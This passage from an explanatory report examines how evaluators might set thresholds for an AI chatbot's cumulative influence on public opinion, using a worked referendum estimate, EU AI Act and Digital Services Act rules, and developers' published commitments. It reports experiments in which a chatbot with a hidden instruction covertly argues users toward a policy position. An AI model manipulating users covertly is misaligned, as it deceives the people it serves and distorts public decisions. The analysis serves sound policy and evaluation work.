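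| Spread | Users repeat the chatbot's arguments to others | Users keep those arguments to themselves |

Current evidence suggests that small shifts are more likely to add up than cancel out, because leading models share a default lean and distort people's writing in similar ways. Evidence on how long the shifts last is closer to the sceptics' view that the effects of single conversations fade, though the results from X's feed suggest that some effects may persist.

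An experiment could test both the direction and duration of opinion shifts by randomly assigning people who have never used a chatbot to a slanted or a balanced one. The slanted chatbot would push everyone the same way, but only on subjects users raised. Researchers would then replace it with the balanced one and keep measuring opinions for several months. If opinions returned to the control group's level, a total based on the peak effect would overstate the lasting change. If they did not, withdrawing a slanted model would not be enough to undo its influence.

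## Where an evaluation should set its threshold

Developers release new models every few months, so evaluators have to choose a threshold before researchers know how far small shifts add up. A threshold is a result that obliges a developer to act, for example by investigating further, changing the model or delaying its release. Evaluators also have to choose what to measure, and a model that passes easily on one measure can fail badly on another.

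### Five candidate thresholds

| Threshold | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Effect per user | A strongly persuasive model, even one with few users | A slight slant in a very popular model |
| Expected number of people changed | A slight slant in a very popular model | Whether the changes matter, or are for the worse |
| Probability of tipping an outcome | Influence on a close election | Losses that build up by degrees, and damage to public debate |
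| Rate of manipulative acts | Lies and threats, including those that fail | Accurate but one-sided answers |
| Difference from a baseline | Influence that people would not otherwise have met | Any harm that the baseline does too |

Limiting the effect per user is the simplest option, because an evaluator can detect a strong effect with a few hundred participants. But the result depends heavily on how participants encounter the message. In the experiment on universal basic income (UBI), one open conversation moved opinion by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by about one. A five-point limit would fail the chatbot in the first setting and pass it in the second. The same limit would also have failed every newer model that Chen and colleagues tested in assigned conversations, so it would not help anyone choose between them. A per-user limit is more useful when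 the audience is small but powerful, such as 200 legislators who share a research assistant.

If the threshold is a number of people changed, the effect it allows per user shrinks as the audience grows. Suppose the limit is 100,000 people. A chatbot with a million users reaches it by changing the mind of one user in ten, and a chatbot with 100 million users by changing one in a thousand. With the design that Velez and colleagues used, detecting a one-point shift would take about 37,000 respondents, and detecting a shift a tenth as large would take 100 times as many, or 3.7 million. An effect that small is practically impossible to measure directly, so the developer of a very popular chatbot could not show by experiment that it was under the limit. The count also treats all changes as equal, so a person who switches coffee brands counts as much as one who refuses a vaccine.

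The probability of tipping an outcome comes closest to what people fear about elections, but it depends on the election as much as on the model. A shift that has a 2% chance of changing the winner of a tied race has almost none if one candidate is 15 points ahead, and a developer can't retrain its model whenever the polls narrow. Evaluators could instead use a standard test case, such as a tied national election in each country where the model is popular, much as bank regulators test every bank against the same hypothetical recession. Even then, the measure can't be applied to savers who lose $2 each, because there is no outcome to tip.

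An evaluator can set a maximum rate of manipulative acts without measuring anyone's opinions, and can account for scale by lowering that maximum as the audience grows.

When a threshold is set relative to a baseline, the choice of baseline can decide the result. Velez and colleagues note that their covert chatbot affected how people rate a candidate about as much as a campaign advertisement does. The chatbot would therefore pass if the rule allowed it as much influence as an advertisement, but if the baseline were the same chatbot without the hidden instruction, the whole effect would count against it. For people who ask a question, a search engine is a more natural comparison, since many would otherwise have searched. But if the search results lean the same way as the chatbot, the comparison will show no difference. The baseline can also drift. If evaluators compare each model with the previous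 one and tolerate half a point of extra influence, ten releases could add five points without any of them failing.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a country holds a referendum on introducing a universal basic income. Thirty million people vote and the polls show a tie. Ten million of the people who intend to vote against it use the same chatbot, which covertly argues for a yes vote and shifts them by one percentage point, as in the field experiment.

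1. One percent of 10 million is 100,000, so 100,000 people switch from no to yes.
2. The margin moves by twice as much, 200,000 votes. Out of 30 million votes, that is 0.67 percentage points.
3. With a forecast SD of 4 points, as in the earlier examples, the chance that the measure would otherwise have lost by less than 0.67 points is about 7%.

The 7% rests on several assumptions:

- The effect is the same in a real campaign, where voters hear from both sides, as it was in the experiment, and it lasts until polling day.
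- A tied vote has about 15 million opponents, so two thirds of them use this one chatbot.
- Everyone who changes their mind votes yes. If they stayed at home instead, the margin would move by about half as much.
- Without the hidden instruction, the same people would have used an unslanted chatbot.

The one-point shift is an intention-to-treat effect, so it already allows for users who never encounter the argument.

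| Assumption changed | Movement towards yes | Chance that yes wins because of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 points | 7% |
| Effect of 3.7 points (top of the 95% interval) | 2.47 points | 23% |
| Effect of −1.6 points (bottom of the interval) | −1.07 points | 0% |
| 5 million opponents use the chatbot, not 10 million | 0.33 points | 3% |
| Forecast SD of 2 points | 0.67 points | 13% |
| Forecast SD of 8 points | 0.67 points | 3% |
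| Polls show the measure losing by 5 points | 0.67 points | 3% |

Uncertainty about the size of the effect matters most. Halving the audience or doubling the forecast's error roughly halves the chance of the feared harm, whereas that chance ranges from zero to 23% across the effects that fit the experiment. At the bottom of that range, the arguments backfire, and there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that the chatbot makes the measure fail when it would otherwise have passed. A 15-point lead for no would change the answer even more, cutting the chance of the feared harm to less than 0.01%, but polls would reveal a lead that large, and there is no similar source for the size of the effect.

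A larger experiment would give a much more precise estimate. If one with 37,000 respondents also found a one-point shift, its 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 1.7 points, and the chance of changing the winner would be between about 2% and 11%.

Until then, an evaluator has to decide which figure in the range counts. If the limit is a 10% chance of changing a tied vote, the covert chatbot passes when judged by the best estimate but fails when judged by the top of the interval. Using the top stops developers from passing by running a study too small to find anything, because a small study has a wide interval. But a harmless chatbot may then fail because its developer cannot afford a large study.

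### When a small effect is worth acting on

Public health officials have long had to decide whether to act on risks that are tiny for each person. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. A measure that prevents those cases may greatly benefit the population but offer little to each person who takes part, which Rose called the prevention paradox. When Britain introduced mass immunisation against diphtheria, for example, roughly 600 children had to be vaccinated to save one life.

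A per-user threshold can miss most of the people whose views an AI changes. If 10,000 unusually suggestible users each have a 20% chance of changing sides, and 10 million ordinary users each have a 1% chance, then about 2,000 suggestible users and 100,000 ordinary users will change sides. An evaluator who looked only for strong effects would find the suggestible users and miss about 98% of the changes.

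The comparison with blood pressure is imperfect because opposite changes of opinion cancel out in a vote, while one person's low blood pressure does nothing to offset another's high blood pressure. Preventing a change of mind also may not be good, whereas preventing a death plainly is.

Rose also thought officials could more readily ask a whole population to remove an unnatural cause of disease, such as smoking, than to take a new protection, such as a drug. When each person gains little from the drug, even a small risk of side effects could outweigh the benefit. Deleting a hidden instruction from a chatbot is like removing a cause. Training the chatbot to argue users out of their supposed misconceptions is more like giving everyone a drug, so it needs much stronger evidence that it does no harm.

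Psychologists disagree about how to judge small effects. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) proposed benchmarks for correlations, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. They suggested that a correlation of 0.05 is very small for explaining a single event but could matter before long if its effects accumulate. In baseball, for example, a batter's skill explains very little of what happens in one turn at bat but a great deal over a season. Converted to a correlation, the covert chatbot's effect is about 0.017, a third of their lowest benchmark, and the open conversation's is about 0.18, close to the 0.20 they call medium.

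Anvari, Kievit and colleagues (2023) replied to arguments of this kind in *Not All Effects Are Indispensable*. They worry that researchers will go from automatically dismissing small effects to automatically accepting them. They want anyone who claims that an effect matters at scale to explain what could amplify or counteract it in the wider world, so that others can check the reasoning.

Their advice suits evaluators better than a fixed benchmark does. A correlation of 0.017 could be trivial or decisive, depending on the number of users and how close the vote is. In the referendum, the voting system amplifies the effect by adding up individual changes, while rival campaigns and forgetting counteract it. If an evaluator lists these influences, critics can dispute specific ones.

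### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It defines this partly as distorting beliefs or behaviour by "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Unlike the Commission's reading of the ban in Article 5, this definition does not require a significant effect on each person. It covers persuasion as well as deception, but it refers to "strategic" distortion, which may exclude a slant that arises by accident in training.

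The chapter treats a model's reach and number of users as things that can increase a risk, and says developers should consider how fast people are adopting their models. But when developers set thresholds for each of the four risks, they only have to define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities. Estimates of the total risk are optional. A company could therefore record that its model has a billion users and still judge it only by how well it persuades one person at a time. Another company could include the referendum calculation in a tier, for instance by setting a limit on the chance of changing a tied vote.

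Developers must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. One suggested format is a range of percentages for the likelihood and a range in euros for the damage. In the referendum example, the likelihood can be given as a percentage, but nobody can put a value in euros on a changed result. The chapter also allows ratings in words, such as "moderate". It requires a safety margin for uncertainty, which is a reason to look beyond the best estimate of 7%.

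CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out (2025) that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. But they have to set the level in advance, so they cannot quietly relax it as a release date approaches. They only have to publish summaries of their assessments in limited circumstances, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has chosen a sensible level.

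The code also lets developers compare a new model with a "safe reference model", which can be a model already on the market when the code appeared. If the new model is similarly safe, its developer is exempt from some duties, such as giving independent evaluators free access after release. The comparison relies largely on benchmark scores and known differences between the models. It would not reveal a slant that both models share, or a tenfold increase in users unless the developer recognised that the larger audience had created a materially different risk.

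The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) calls the code's wording on manipulation too vague and asks for a separate category covering civic discourse and elections. It also notes that the AI Act classes election-related systems as high-risk only if someone intends them to influence voters, which is hard to prove for a system with many uses. The code is voluntary, and Meta did not sign it, but the Act still applies to companies that don't sign.

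### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act sets its threshold by audience size. An online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU can face extra duties, even if no one has shown that it changes people's minds. ChatGPT passed this threshold, and on 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine. OpenAI must start assessing and reducing systemic risks, including risks to elections, by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

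It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as applying to information retrieval but not to the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider the question open. They note that the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search in the EU are only some of its users there, and that many conversations never involve a web search. But OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function. If regulators leave it out, the rules on search would not cover a chatbot that slips an argument into a conversation about household budgets, as the one in the UBI experiment did.

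The designation will also help outsiders investigate, because vetted researchers can request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and OpenAI must submit to independent audits. Other researchers can obtain only publicly accessible data, which is little help in studying private conversations. The law sets no numerical threshold, so a company that finds a one-point shift has to decide for itself, at least at first, whether that is a risk to elections.

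### What developers promise

Some developers already consider the size of their audience when they write rules. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the reply that would be best as a policy for all of them, which is a good answer to the excuse that a single conversation makes no difference.

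In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) promises not to let them be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. But it permits most persuasion that a user asks for, such as a request to change the user's mind about taxes, and it lets businesses that build on its models give them a one-sided view. In one example, a business instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model tells a user that it opposes affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, though its separate usage policies forbid some kinds of deliberate deception.

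OpenAI holds its own products to a stricter standard. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. OpenAI would break this promise if it put the hidden instruction from the UBI experiment in ChatGPT's system prompt. The promise covers only system messages, so a slant that came from training would not break it.

Promises like these need testing. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models, using language models to judge whether replies followed developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average against OpenAI's rules, but did worse on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. That model is old, but the method would work on any new one. But the method cannot show whether a company has kept a promise about "scaled" manipulation, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has specified how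 many people a model may influence, or by how much, before the company must act.

### Whether an aggregate threshold condemns everything popular

The main objection to a limit on total influence is that every successful form of mass communication would break it. A public health advertisement that reaches 50 million people and persuades one in 500 to get vaccinated changes 100,000 decisions. A popular newspaper or documentary might do the same. A perfectly balanced chatbot would also change many minds, because people who learn more about a subject sometimes reach a different conclusion. Banning all of this would be absurd, so the total cannot be what makes influence wrong.

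One reply is to count only persuasion in a particular direction. An evaluator would compare a chatbot with a balanced version of itself and ignore any changes of mind that both produce. A balanced chatbot would then pass no matter how many users it had. But someone has to decide what balance means, and on some subjects the evidence favours one side. An accurate answer about vaccines will move most doubters the same way, and a chatbot that gave both sides equal space would be misleading. An evaluation that counted only the overall direction would also pass a chatbot that drove supporters and opponents of a policy further apart.

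Concealment is a better way to separate the covert chatbot from the health advertisement. People who see the advertisement know that someone wants to persuade them and can be wary. In the UBI experiment, participants rated how much their conversation partner was trying to persuade them. The open conversation scored 1.55 SD higher than a chat about autumn, while the covert chatbot scored only 0.13 SD higher than an ordinary one. Open persuasion may also be worse for a company because users may like the replies less. Velez and colleagues took messages from the covert conversations, generated new replies with the openly persuasive instruction, and scored the covert and open replies using software that predicts which replies users prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher.

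A developer does not seem to be concealing an accidental slant if it does not know about it. But if it finds that its model turns users against a tax, and releases the model without telling anyone, it is keeping a secret. Telling users would meet part of the complaint but might not remove the effect, because warning people about biased writing assistants did not stop the assistants from shifting their opinions.

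Accountability also matters. Anyone can read a newspaper's editorial and publish a reply, and voters can dismiss a government whose health campaign misled them. A chatbot's answers are mostly private and differ between users, so critics may never see the answers they would need to rebut. A developer that allows regular outside audits and corrects the faults they find has a stronger claim to be treated like a newspaper. The audits have to happen before an election, because correcting a fault afterwards will not change the result.

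The objection defeats a threshold that automatically bans a model, but an evaluator can instead use a threshold to choose which models to examine closely. Suppose an evaluator investigates any model with more than a 5% chance of changing a tied national vote. The chatbot in the referendum would qualify, and the evaluator would then ask whether it pushes people one way, whether they know, and who can check. If a hidden instruction causes the push, the developer should remove it. If the slant is accidental, the developer should disclose it and try to correct it in training. If the chatbot is accurate, open about its aims and available to auditors, the developer may have nothing to change. A chatbot with a billion users would cross the threshold with even a slight slant, so its developer should expect an examination at every major release.
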